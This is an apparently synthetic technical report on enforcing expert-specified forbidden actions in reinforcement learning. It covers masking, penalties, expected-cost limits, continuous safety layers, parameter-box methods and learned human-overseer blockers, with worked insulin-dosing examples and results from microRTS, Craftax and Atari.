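# Forbidding actions that experts judge unsafe in reinforcement learning

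## What it means to forbid an action in a state

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Training favours whatever raises the score, which can include actions no doctor or driving instructor would permit. One remedy is to have experts name the actions that are forbidden in particular situations, and to build the program so that it never chooses them. Researchers have tried this in games, simulated driving, insulin dosing and intensive care. The rule is easy to state, but it takes more explaining to show how much it reduces performance and how it differs from penalizing the program for bad actions.

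### States, actions and policies

In an invented example, a program sets the insulin dose for a patient with diabetes every hour. It bases each dose on the *state* $s$, which consists of the glucose reading, recent meals and the insulin still active in the body. The *action* $a$ is the dose, which can be none, small or large. Each action earns a *reward* $r(s,a)$, a number set by the designers, such as one point for every hour in which glucose stays below an upper limit. The next state $s'$ occurs with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. A problem with these parts is called a Markov decision process. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

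A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. *Policy search* means looking directly for the policy with the highest expected return, or for the parameters of a neural network that computes it. Two functions help compare policies. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards.

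The reward in the example has no term for low glucose, so a large dose at bedtime could earn points all night while the patient's glucose fell dangerously far. The designers could try to fix the reward, but this is hard. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a hand-written reward may miss fine details, and that safety requirements are hard to teach through human feedback when they are conditional or rarely apply. A diabetologist may find it much easier to rule out a large dose at bedtime with this reading than to decide how many points a night of low glucose should lose.

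### The hazard set

Collect all such objections into a set $H$ of state-action pairs. The restriction is then

$$\pi(a\mid s)=0\quad\text{for every }(s,a)\in H.$$

The *allowed actions* in a state $s$, written $A_H(s)$, are the actions $a$ for which $(s, a)$ is not in $H$. Because $H$ contains pairs of states and actions, it can forbid a large dose at bedtime and still allow it after a heavy lunch, when it may be the right treatment.

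This set has no standard name. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) uses the term "catastrophic states or actions", *Safe Policy Search with Gaussian Process Models* (2017) uses "unsafe (dangerous) states", and *Learning Robust Controllers Via Probabilistic Model-Based Policy Search* (2021) uses "hazardous regions". The definitions also differ. The sets in the 2017 and 2021 papers contain only states, and both papers limit the risk of entering them instead of ruling it out. This report uses *hazard set* for all of them.

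For a small problem, an expert can go through the states one by one and list the unsafe actions in each. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) describes this as feasible when there are few states and actions but impractical in more complex environments, where a rule based on a few measurements has to replace the list. Either way, the guarantee covers only what the expert has forbidden, and the expert may forbid safe actions or allow unsafe ones. Formal methods can give a stronger guarantee. The check that Krasowski and colleagues describe may reject some safe actions but never passes an unsafe one, provided that its model covers everything relevant to safety in the real system.

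### Masking an old policy, or searching for a new one

The quickest way to impose $H$ on an existing policy is *masking*: set the forbidden probabilities to zero and rescale the rest so that they sum to one. For a finite list of actions, as Krasowski and colleagues write it (in slightly different notation),

$$\pi_H(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b\in A_H(s)}\pi(b\mid s)}\ \text{ if }a\in A_H(s),\qquad \pi_H(a\mid s)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

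Now suppose the bedtime dose is the only decision in the whole problem. The large dose has value 10, the small dose 8 and no dose 5. A finished policy chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its expected value is 8.4. The diabetologist forbids the large dose. Masking leaves 0.3 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4, and the value drops to

$$0.6\times 8+0.4\times 5=6.8.$$

A new search under the same constraint finds a better policy, which puts all the probability on the small dose and scores 8. Without the constraint, the optimum is 10.

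The constraint causes the drop from 10 to 8, and no method that respects it can avoid that loss. The further drop to 6.8 comes from reusing a policy that had only a weak preference between the two remaining doses. Masking keeps their odds at three to two, regardless of how much each dose is worth.

Masking also fails when the policy always gives the large dose. Masking that dose leaves no probability to rescale, so the formula divides zero by zero even though two doses remain allowed.

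Krasowski and colleagues describe two other ways to enforce the same restriction, both of which change the policy's choice only if it is forbidden. Replacement substitutes an allowed action, chosen either at random or from a fixed fallback. Projection substitutes the nearest allowed action, if a distance between actions is defined. In the example, random replacement gives 6.65, a fallback of no dose gives 5.9, and projection from the large dose to the small one gives 7.4. All of these policies satisfy $\pi(a\mid s)=0$ on $H$ exactly, so the constraint alone doesn't determine which allowed action replaces a forbidden one.

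With more than one decision, a new search has another advantage, because it can take the restriction into account before the program meets it. The *Bellman equation* expresses the value of an action through the best value available in the next state. Under the restriction, the maximum runs over allowed actions only:

$$Q_H^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'\in A_H(s')}Q_H^*(s',a').$$

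Krasowski and colleagues make the same change to the deep Q-network, a method that trains a neural network to estimate these values.

Leaving forbidden actions in the maximum can make the program choose worse actions in earlier states. Suppose that in the evening it can choose between two meal-and-dose plans. The first leads to the bedtime state above, and the second leads to a state with no forbidden actions, where the best action is worth 9. For simplicity, this example ignores discounting and the rewards along the way. If the program takes the maximum over all actions, it values the first plan at 10 and chooses it, but the large dose is forbidden at bedtime, so it gets 8. If the program takes the maximum over only the allowed actions, it values the first plan at 8, so it chooses the second and gets 9. Masking a finished policy at bedtime cannot recover the lost point, because the program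 chose the wrong plan hours earlier. Masking during training also raises a question about the gradients from which the policy learns.

Both formulas need at least one allowed action in every state. Otherwise the rescaling has a zero denominator and the maximum runs over an empty set. Formal methods build this requirement in. Krasowski and colleagues count a state as provably safe only if it has a verified action, and a verified action may lead only to states of the same kind. By induction, a system that starts in such a state never runs out of options before the episode ends. (The very last state is exempt, because nothing follows it.)

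A list of rules written by experts does not guarantee that every state has an allowed action. One rule might forbid withholding insulin above a certain reading, and another might forbid giving any within an hour of the last dose. Each rule is sensible, but together they leave a patient who meets both conditions with no allowed dose, not even zero. Someone has to rank the rules or choose a fallback action in advance. Doing nothing is usually an available action, but in medicine it is a treatment decision like any other. Even when a state has allowed actions, one of them may lead to a later state from which harm is unavoidable.

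### What the restriction costs over many steps

An identity known as the performance-difference lemma extends the one-state arithmetic to long sequences of decisions. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state it in the discounted setting. It uses the *advantage* $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, which measures how much better action $a$ is than the policy's usual behaviour in $s$. It also uses the visitation distribution $d^{\pi}(s)$, the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state. For any two policies,

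$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'}}\Big[\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\Big].$$

The proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) follows one trajectory under $\pi'$. The expected advantage at each step equals the expected reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. When the discounted advantages are added up, the intermediate values cancel in pairs, leaving the return of $\pi'$ minus the starting value under $\pi$.

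Let $\pi$ be the unconstrained optimum, with action values $Q^*$. Let $\pi'$ be a policy that takes, in every state, the allowed action with the highest $Q^*$. Define the shortfall in a state as

$$\Delta(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a)-\max_{a\in A_H(s)}Q^*(s,a).$$

Then the cost of the restriction is

$$V^{*}(s_0)-V^{\pi'}(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\,\Delta(s).$$

The shortfall is zero in any state where one of the best actions is still allowed. The total shortfall therefore depends on how often the restricted policy reaches states where a forbidden action was best, and on how much better that action was than the best allowed one. The number of forbidden state-action pairs hardly matters, because ten thousand of them add nothing to the shortfall if the policy never visits their states, while a single pair can add a lot if the patient is in that state every night.

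With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100. If the agent earns at most one point per hour, the highest possible return is also 100. If the restricted policy spends 2% of its discounted time in states with a shortfall of 2 points, the restriction lowers the return by 4. At 20%, it lowers the return by 40.

These figures are exact for a policy that follows $Q^*$ wherever it can. They are an upper bound for the best restricted policy, because it can avoid states where the best action is forbidden. In the evening example, the policy that follows $Q^*$ reaches the bedtime state and loses 2 points. The best restricted policy takes the other plan and loses 1 point, and this loss arises in the evening, in a state with no forbidden actions.

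*Dual Approximation Policy Optimization* (2024) also states the identity with the two policies exchanged. This version weights states by how often the *unconstrained* optimum visits them. It gives another upper bound on the return lost to the restriction, because only states where the unconstrained optimum takes a forbidden action can add to that loss. This is useful before anyone has trained a restricted policy, since one can run the unrestricted policy in a simulator and count how often it breaks the experts' rules. If it almost never does, the restriction will probably reduce return only slightly, unless the few violations are worth a great deal.

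These losses are all measured in units of the reward, and the reward in the example was defective. The 2 points lost at bedtime are points for avoiding high glucose, from a formula that gives low glucose no weight. If the reward had properly penalized the night-time danger, the large dose would not have been the best action, and forbidding it would not have reduced the return. A measured loss of return could mean either that the experts were too cautious or that they knew something the reward left out, and the return alone is not enough to determine which.

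### Expected-cost limits

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses softer restrictions. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count the limit on expected cumulative cost among the most popular. A decision problem with such a limit is a *constrained Markov decision process*. To apply it to a hazard set, charge a cost of 1 for every forbidden action and require

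$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{(s_t,a_t)\in H\}\Big]\le\xi.$$

At bedtime, a limit of $\xi=0.1$ lets the program give the large dose on up to one night in ten. The best policy gives it that often and scores $0.1\times10+0.9\times8=8.2$. Because the limit applies to an average, this policy satisfies it while still giving the dose the diabetologist ruled out on one night in ten. Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints that must hold with probability one usually bring more safety and less reward.

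Some papers limit the probability of *ever* entering an unsafe state. The expected number of entries is never smaller than that probability, so capping the expected number also caps the probability. The reverse does not hold, because a policy with a 1% chance of ten violations has the same expected count as one with a 10% chance of a single violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a suitable cumulative limit can imply the probabilistic constraint without being equivalent to it. The two constraints are equivalent when a violation can happen only once per trajectory, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves for a suitably discounted version of the probability.

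When the limit $\xi$ on expected cost is zero, it is equivalent to the hard constraint on every state that the policy can reach. The cost is a sum of nonnegative terms, so its expectation is zero only if every term is zero with probability one. For a pair $(s,a)$ in $H$, the probability of the violation at time $t$ is the probability of being in $s$ at that time multiplied by $\pi(a\mid s)$. If the policy can reach $s$, the first factor is positive at some time, so $\pi(a\mid s)$ must be zero.

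In states that the policy never reaches in the model, a zero limit doesn't restrict which actions the policy can take, but the hard constraint still does. So if a real patient enters a state that was impossible in the model, only the hard constraint restricts the dose.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, rely on the same step from expectation to certainty. They also show why allowing no violations is easier to handle than allowing one or two: the policy doesn't have to count them. If a trajectory may contain a limited number of violations, the best policy may have to remember how many have already occurred, so a rule that looks only at the current state may not be enough.

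### Penalties

A *penalty* leaves every action available but subtracts $p$ points for a forbidden one. At bedtime, the large dose is worth $10-p$. It remains the best choice if $p$ is below 2, and the small dose is better if $p$ is above 2. At exactly 2 they tie, and every mixture of the two is optimal, so a penalty is a poor way to hit an intermediate target such as giving the large dose one night in ten. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that with a non-zero risk limit, even the theoretically correct penalty admits some solutions that are too cautious and others that break the limit.

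| Restriction at bedtime | Probability of the large dose | Value, before any penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| Penalty of 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Penalty of 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Expected-cost limit of 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| Expected-cost limit of 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Hard constraint, new search | 0 | 8 |
| Hard constraint, old policy masked | 0 | 6.8 |

A large enough penalty $p$ eliminates forbidden actions if the search finds the exact optimum. Suppose rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and every state has an allowed action. The return from taking a forbidden action is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)-p$, while the return from taking only allowed actions is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Any penalty above $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$ therefore makes every forbidden action worse than taking only allowed ones. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty just over 100 is enough.

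Matters get worse when the penalty attaches to the eventual harm instead of the action, because discounting shrinks it in the meantime. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out the size for deterministic problems in which a doomed system reaches an unsafe state within $k$ steps and then loses $C$ points at every step for ever. It suffices that

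$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{k}}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, a delay of 10 steps requires a $C$ of about 1.9, and a delay of 50 steps about 193. Massiani and colleagues prove a similar result, also for deterministic dynamics. If the time to failure has an upper bound, every exact optimum is safe and optimal for the constrained problem once the penalty is large enough. The penalty needed depends heavily on the reward. In their satellite simulation, any positive penalty was enough when the satellite was rewarded only for reaching the equilibrium point. When it was rewarded for being near the right position at any speed, the penalty had to be 111 times the reward.

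A policy that is still learning is not exactly optimal, so the argument does not apply to it. Thomas and colleagues note that a learner without a model of its environment has to commit violations before it can learn to avoid them. A penalty therefore has no effect before the first violation. Many policies also give every action some probability. If the bedtime policy weights each dose by the exponential of its value, as is common, a penalty of 5 still leaves the large dose with a probability of about 4.5%. A penalty of 10 reduces this to about 0.03%, and no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

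*ROSARL* (2023) reports that penalties that are too small lead to unsafe behaviour, while overly large ones can slow learning. With neural networks, changing the estimated value of one state also changes the estimates for others, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty then ensures safety. Experiments on Atari games and on sepsis treatment have measured how penalties fail in practice.

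The hard constraint avoids this problem because it holds from the first step of training, however poor the value estimates are. It can also be combined with a penalty. Krasowski and colleagues found that training went better on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor, when the program lost points each time the safety check blocked an unsafe action. The penalty only sped up learning, since the check had already stopped the action.

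## Masking forbidden actions during training

A neural-network policy learns through small changes to its parameters, each in a direction that should raise the expected return. A mask alters the probabilities after the network has computed them, so it isn't obvious that the usual formula for that direction still holds. Huang and Ontañón (2020) answered this question in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, then tested masking in microRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The game's rules determine which actions are forbidden. For instance, a player cannot give an order to an empty square. Nobody has to judge which actions are dangerous, so the experiments test only the method of enforcement.

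### The gradient under a mask

The network gives each action $i$ a score $l_i$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $e^{l_i}/\sum_j e^{l_j}$. To mask an action, the program overwrites its score with a very negative number just before the softmax; Huang and Ontañón use $-10^8$ as an example. The exponential of that number is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, so the allowed actions share all the probability, which gives the rescaled policy $\pi_H$ defined earlier.

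Suppose there are four actions, all with a score of 1, so each has probability 0.25. The program takes the first one and earns a return of 1. A policy-gradient method then moves the scores along the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability, multiplied by the return. For the chosen action, the entry in this gradient is one minus its probability. For every other action, it is minus that action's probability:

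$$(0.75,\,-0.25,\,-0.25,\,-0.25).$$

With the third action masked, the other three have probability 1/3 each, and the gradient becomes

$$(0.67,\,-0.33,\,0,\,-0.33).$$

The program has replaced the third score with a constant, so the network's original score for that action no longer affects the outcome. The derivative with respect to that original score is therefore zero.

The policy gradient theorem, which justifies updates of this kind, requires action probabilities that are differentiable in the network's parameters. Masking preserves this property because, in any given state, it either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked update is therefore a valid policy gradient for the masked policy, which is the one that will act, but not for the policy the network would follow without the mask. In the bedtime example, training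 with the mask would shift probability from no dose to the small dose.

The zero has a side effect. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* 

A 2026 paper points out that training lowers an allowed action's score when its result is disappointing, but never lowers a masked action's own score, however bad the action is.

### Masks and penalties in microRTS

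In the experiments, workers collected resources on square maps for up to 200 steps. The agent earned one point for each resource harvested and another for bringing it to the base. Each action had eight parts, including the square of the unit that should act and the square of the unit to attack. Usually only two units could act, so a randomly chosen square contained one of them with probability 1/8 on a 4×4 map and 1/288 on a 24×24 map. The mask covered only the choices of acting unit and attack target. Huang and Ontañón left the other parts unmasked for simplicity, so the agent could still choose invalid values for them.

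The agents trained for 500,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, and each setting was run four times. The comparison agents had no mask and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for every invalid action. The table gives the average return over the last ten episodes.

| Map | Best penalty setting | Mask | Mask removed after training | Mask ignored in the gradient |
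|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 33.53 | 59.61 |
| 10×10 | 0.50 | 40.00 | 25.93 | 40.00 |
| 16×16 | 1.00 | 40.00 | 17.32 | 40.00 |
| 24×24 | 0.50 | 40.00 | 17.37 | 38.50 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and their size mattered. A penalty of 0.01 gave the full 40 points, 0.1 gave 30 and 1 gave none. On the larger maps, no setting scored more than one point. The masked agents found their first reward within 0.08% of training, or about 400 steps, while the penalised agents needed between 0.4% and 3.4%. On the 10×10 map, agents with a penalty of 1 learned to avoid the penalty but not to do the task, finishing with no invalid unit selections and no resources.

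The last column shows a variant that samples actions from the masked policy but computes the gradient as if there were no mask. It did surprisingly well, and on the smallest map the agent crossed to the far side for extra resources. But this variant collects data with one policy and computes the update for another. Its policy changed far more between updates than with the correct gradient, and on the 24×24 map its agents took 49% of training to reach 40 points, compared with 18% for the correct gradient. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) later found the correct gradient clearly better in the full game.

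A mask would probably help a medical policy less than these gains suggest. An invalid order in microRTS only wastes a turn, so forbidding it doesn't reduce the return, and on the largest map the mask rules out almost every square. A diabetologist who forbids one dose out of three shrinks the search much less, and may forbid the dose with the highest reward.

### Why training without a mask goes wrong

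In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) give a reason besides wasted turns why unmasked training fails. If an action is invalid everywhere the agent has been so far, each update lowers the action's score in those states. Because the network uses the same parameters in many states, the score also falls in states the agent hasn't reached, and the action may be valid and necessary in some of them.

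In the insulin example, suppose a program has practised only at bedtime and loses points whenever it gives the large dose. The resulting updates can also lower that dose's score after a heavy lunch, when it is the right treatment. The program may then hardly ever try the large dose when it first has to treat a patient after such a lunch.

For policies whose scores are linear in shared features, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the action's probability in the unvisited state is at most $e^{-K}/n$, where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ is the sum of the reductions carried over at each step. The proof assumes that the invalid action is always worse than some valid one, and that the features of visited and unvisited states overlap. Actions in a hazard set may not meet the first condition. For example, the large bedtime dose earned the most reward, so training with neither a mask nor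 a penalty would make it more likely.

Their experiments used Craftax, a game of crafting and dungeon exploration with 43 actions. One of them, descending a staircase, is valid only when the agent is on a staircase. Without a mask, the probability of choosing it there fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million. The agents eventually recovered, and those with the strongest network ended with a return of 43.9, against 45.6 for masked agents. Long enough training can therefore close much of the gap between masked and unmasked agents, which looked total in microRTS, although the unmasked agent takes many invalid actions along the way.

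### Removing the mask

Masked training leaves the network dependent on the mask. When Huang and Ontañón removed it after training, the agents kept some useful behaviour, with returns between 17 and 34. But on the 16×16 map they selected an invalid unit about 165 times per episode, in episodes of at most 200 steps. The effect was worse in Craftax, where the return fell to −0.9 with all three network types that Zabounidis and colleagues tested. They attribute this to a missing training signal. Because the mask determines which actions are valid, training doesn't teach the network to distinguish a state with a staircase from one without.

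A mask used as a safety restriction therefore has to remain in place, with all the information needed to classify the current state. If a sensor fails and the program can no longer determine whether a dose is forbidden, the trained policy provides no backup protection.

Zabounidis and colleagues propose training the network to predict the mask as well. Extra outputs learn from the true mask during training to estimate whether each action is valid, and at deployment their predictions replace the true mask. In Craftax this brought the return back to 43.2, and the predictions were right 99% of the time. That accuracy is good enough for a game, where an error wastes a turn, but the mask is no longer a hard constraint, because some of the remaining errors may let a forbidden action through.

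Sometimes nobody can compute the mask in advance, even for training. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) give the example of engineering design, where checking a single change may take extensive simulation. They study programs that discover the mask by trying actions. In their model, a weighted sum of $d$ known features determines whether an action is valid, and each attempt reveals that sum exactly. A program that never takes an action it could already have ruled out makes at most $d$ mistakes, since $d$ independent measurements fix all the weights. Reboul and colleagues consider penalties a poor way to learn the mask, because penalties mix a fixed yes-or-no fact with noisy rewards. Each mistake wastes an episode of computation in design work, but in medical treatment it would mean giving a patient a forbidden dose.

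### Correcting continuous actions

Many actions are quantities, such as a force or a flow of coolant, and a program cannot go through infinitely many of them one at a time. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a *safety layer* after the policy that moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. The layer watches a measurable quantity $c$, such as a temperature, that must stay below a limit $C$. It predicts the next value with a model that is linear in the action:

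$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^\top a.$$

A small neural network computes $g(s)$, the sensitivity of the quantity to each component of the action. Because the model is linear, the nearest action that meets the limit has a simple formula:

$$a^*=a-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{c(s)+g(s)^\top a-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right).$$

Suppose the temperature is 20, the limit is 22 and the sensitivity is $(1,2)$. The policy proposes the action $(1,2)$, which the model predicts will raise the temperature to 25. The excess is 3 and $g^\top g$ is 5, so $\lambda=0.6$ and the corrected action is $(0.4,\,0.8)$, with a predicted temperature of exactly 22. With several limits, the layer computes a $\lambda$ for each and applies the largest correction, which is exact only if at most one limit matters at a time.

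Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a target, and in the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. They counted no violations with the layer in ten runs of each task. Penalties near the boundaries led to many violations at all six distances they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target. Each violation ended the episode, so the other agents rarely got far enough to find the reward.

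The result of zero violations depended on a safety margin. The layer began correcting the ball when it came within 0.1 of the boundary, but only crossings of the boundary itself counted as violations. The margin compensated for inertia, which a one-step prediction handles badly. The method suits systems in which an action's effects appear quickly, so it is a poor fit for dosing insulin, which acts over hours.

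The layer also depends on how its model was trained. Dalal and colleagues fitted $g$ to 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and those episodes could end in violations. They expect a real plant to have a conservative backup controller for such moments. When they instead kept one random action fixed throughout each episode, the model fitted its data better but the layer worked less well, because the data was less varied. A low prediction error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that such a layer will stop the right actions.

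Later work shows the same sensitivity to unfamiliar conditions. *CALOS* (2026) describes a layer that limits the tilt of a simulated quadrotor to 60 degrees. In ordinary flights, one version never exceeded the roll limit. When flights began far from the intended path, a condition absent from training, another version exceeded the limit for up to three consecutive steps before recovering.

Projection causes its own problem with gradients. In the temperature example, the proposal $(2,4)$ is twice as extreme as $(1,2)$, yet the layer corrects both to $(0.4,\,0.8)$. Both earn the same reward, so training does not favor the milder one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, where they compare two designs. If the learner treats the layer as part of the environment, its value estimates have to capture the layer's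 effect indirectly. If it treats the layer as part of the policy and differentiates through it, the gradient loses the component that points straight out of the safe set. Aliasing harmed the second design more, but with a suitable extra penalty it could match or beat the first. The usual remedy is to penalize the policy in proportion to the size of each correction.

Without such a penalty, a policy may go on proposing unsafe actions indefinitely. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) reports that about two thirds of the accelerations one policy proposed for simulated drones in narrow mazes lay outside the safe set, although every acceleration applied met the constraint to numerical tolerance. Training with the safety layer helped a drone keep moving through a tight bend where a layer added afterwards brought it to a halt. At larger training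 budgets, however, adding the layer afterwards got more drones to the goal.

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) offers an alternative to projection for continuous actions by extending masking to convex sets of allowed actions. One of its methods cuts off the policy's probability distribution at the edge of the set, which is the direct counterpart of masking a finite list of actions.

### Building the restriction into the parameters

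A mask or a safety layer has to run whenever the policy does. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) instead look for a region of parameter values in which every policy is safe without either. They are concerned that a policy that has learned to avoid hazards in one task may forget to do so when it is retrained on another.

SafeAdapt starts from a policy that is already safe and a function that labels each state-action pair as safe or unsafe. A pair is unsafe if the action has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. SafeAdapt lists every state with at least one unsafe action, then computes a box around the current parameters, with a lower and an upper limit for each. To check a box, it passes intervals of parameter values through the network and obtains guaranteed bounds on the outputs. During retraining, it resets any parameter that leaves the box to the nearest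 limit.

The check relies on an argument about probabilities. Suppose a state has $k$ allowed actions whose probabilities add up to more than $k/(k+1)$. At least one of them must then have a probability above $1/(k+1)$, while the forbidden actions together have less than $1/(k+1)$. The most probable action is therefore allowed.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on small grid worlds, with ten runs each. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4×4 grid with holes in the ice, and the holes move between the old task and the new one. After ordinary retraining, the agent still chose safely in 88% of the old task's critical states, but only 10% of its attempts at that task were safe. A common method that penalises changes to important parameters raised these figures to 94% and 60%. SafeAdapt kept both at 100%, and all three methods mastered the new task. On larger grids, up to 8×8, SafeAdapt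 stayed safe on the old task but lost a little performance on the new one.

Safety here is a weaker condition than the hard constraint $\pi(a\mid s)=0$. A policy counts as safe if its most probable action is allowed. This assumes that the deployed program always takes that action. For example, a policy that gives one allowed action a probability of 0.4 and two forbidden actions 0.3 each is safe, but a program that sampled from it would choose a forbidden action 60% of the time. The check on the box is stricter than the definition, but with three allowed actions, a policy that passes it can still give a forbidden action a probability of almost a quarter.

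The guarantee also covers only the old task, so the method does not keep the agent out of the new holes while it explores the new lake. SafeAdapt currently works only where states and actions are finite, because the program has to list every critical state. It therefore cannot handle a patient described by continuous measurements unless someone first divides those measurements into categories.

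## Human overseers who block actions in Atari and driving

Most real dangers aren't covered by a rulebook like the one in microRTS, but a person may recognize them on sight. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games and block each unacceptable action, then trained a neural network to imitate the blocking. Later researchers gave the same job to a driving instructor, first a simulated one and then a real person at a steering wheel.

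### From a human overseer to a learned blocker

Saunders and colleagues forbid only actions that the overseer would never accept, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning may drive too slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian even once.

At each step, the overseer sees the state $s$ and the action $a$ that the agent proposes. If the action is forbidden, the overseer sends a safe action $a^*$ to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward. This scheme, called human intervention reinforcement learning, combines replacement with a penalty. No one writes down the hazard set, which consists of whatever the overseer decides to block.

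Nobody can watch an agent for 100 million steps, so a neural network has to replace the overseer. The program stores each state and action, labelled by whether the person blocked the action. A convolutional network, a standard type of network for images, is trained on this data to predict which actions the person would block. Saunders and colleagues call this network the Blocker. Once it performs well on labelled examples not used in training, it takes over from the person permanently.

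The Blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1, and the program blocks every action whose score exceeds a threshold. A missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block, so the threshold can start very low, even though this also blocks many safe actions. The researchers then raise it until the agent can learn the game. This method favours caution but doesn't guarantee that the Blocker will catch every forbidden action.

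Saunders and Sastry themselves oversaw the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

### Three games with invented catastrophes

Losing at Atari harms nobody, so Saunders and colleagues had to decide what would count as a catastrophe. They also needed a safe replacement for each blocked action.

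| Game | Catastrophe | Replacement for a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | Move up |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | The agent chooses again |

The Road Runner rule could have blocked every action in a state. To prevent this, the program never blocks the action that the Blocker rates as least dangerous. The agent therefore always has an available action, but that action may still be a forbidden one.

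All three catastrophes are *locally avoidable*, meaning that the agent can still escape just before they happen. In Pong, for example, it can move up at the edge of the forbidden zone. The overseer only has to notice imminent danger and know one way out. Losing a point in Pong, however, may result from a decisive mistake made hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle, and an overseer would need a much better understanding of the game to recognize that mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a person can block actions whose harm appears much later, as it often does in medicine.

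Even for these simple catastrophes, some training examples were hard to collect. In Space Invaders, an agent blocked from shooting the left barrier learned to stay to the left of it, where it lost no points. It then went many episodes without passing under the other two barriers, so the overseer had no chance to label shots at them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right of the screen.

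### What the Blocker prevented

Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but overseen agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate from an average of one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. The classifier was unreliable in situations unlike its training data.

Errors in the labels also raised the death rate. An earlier Road Runner Blocker eventually allowed 0.002 deaths per frame. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which reduced the rate to 0.0001.

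The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe attempted by agents it had not seen in training, which had different networks and a different learning algorithm. One of these agents had previously earned points for entering the forbidden zone. A laboratory could therefore pay for human oversight once and use the trained Blocker to test several agents, at least when the hazard is as easy to see as a paddle near the bottom of the screen.

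### Penalties without blocking

Saunders and colleagues compared the Blocker with a penalty alone. At first, a human also blocked the comparison agent's catastrophic actions. After that phase, the agent still lost points for catastrophic actions, but nothing stopped it from taking them.

In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best score any agent had achieved, so an exactly optimal agent would have avoided every catastrophe. This was not possible in Space Invaders, because the learning algorithm used there clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so no penalty could outweigh a whole game's points.

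The penalized agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games. They also scored much lower than the agents with a Blocker, which seemed to learn faster.

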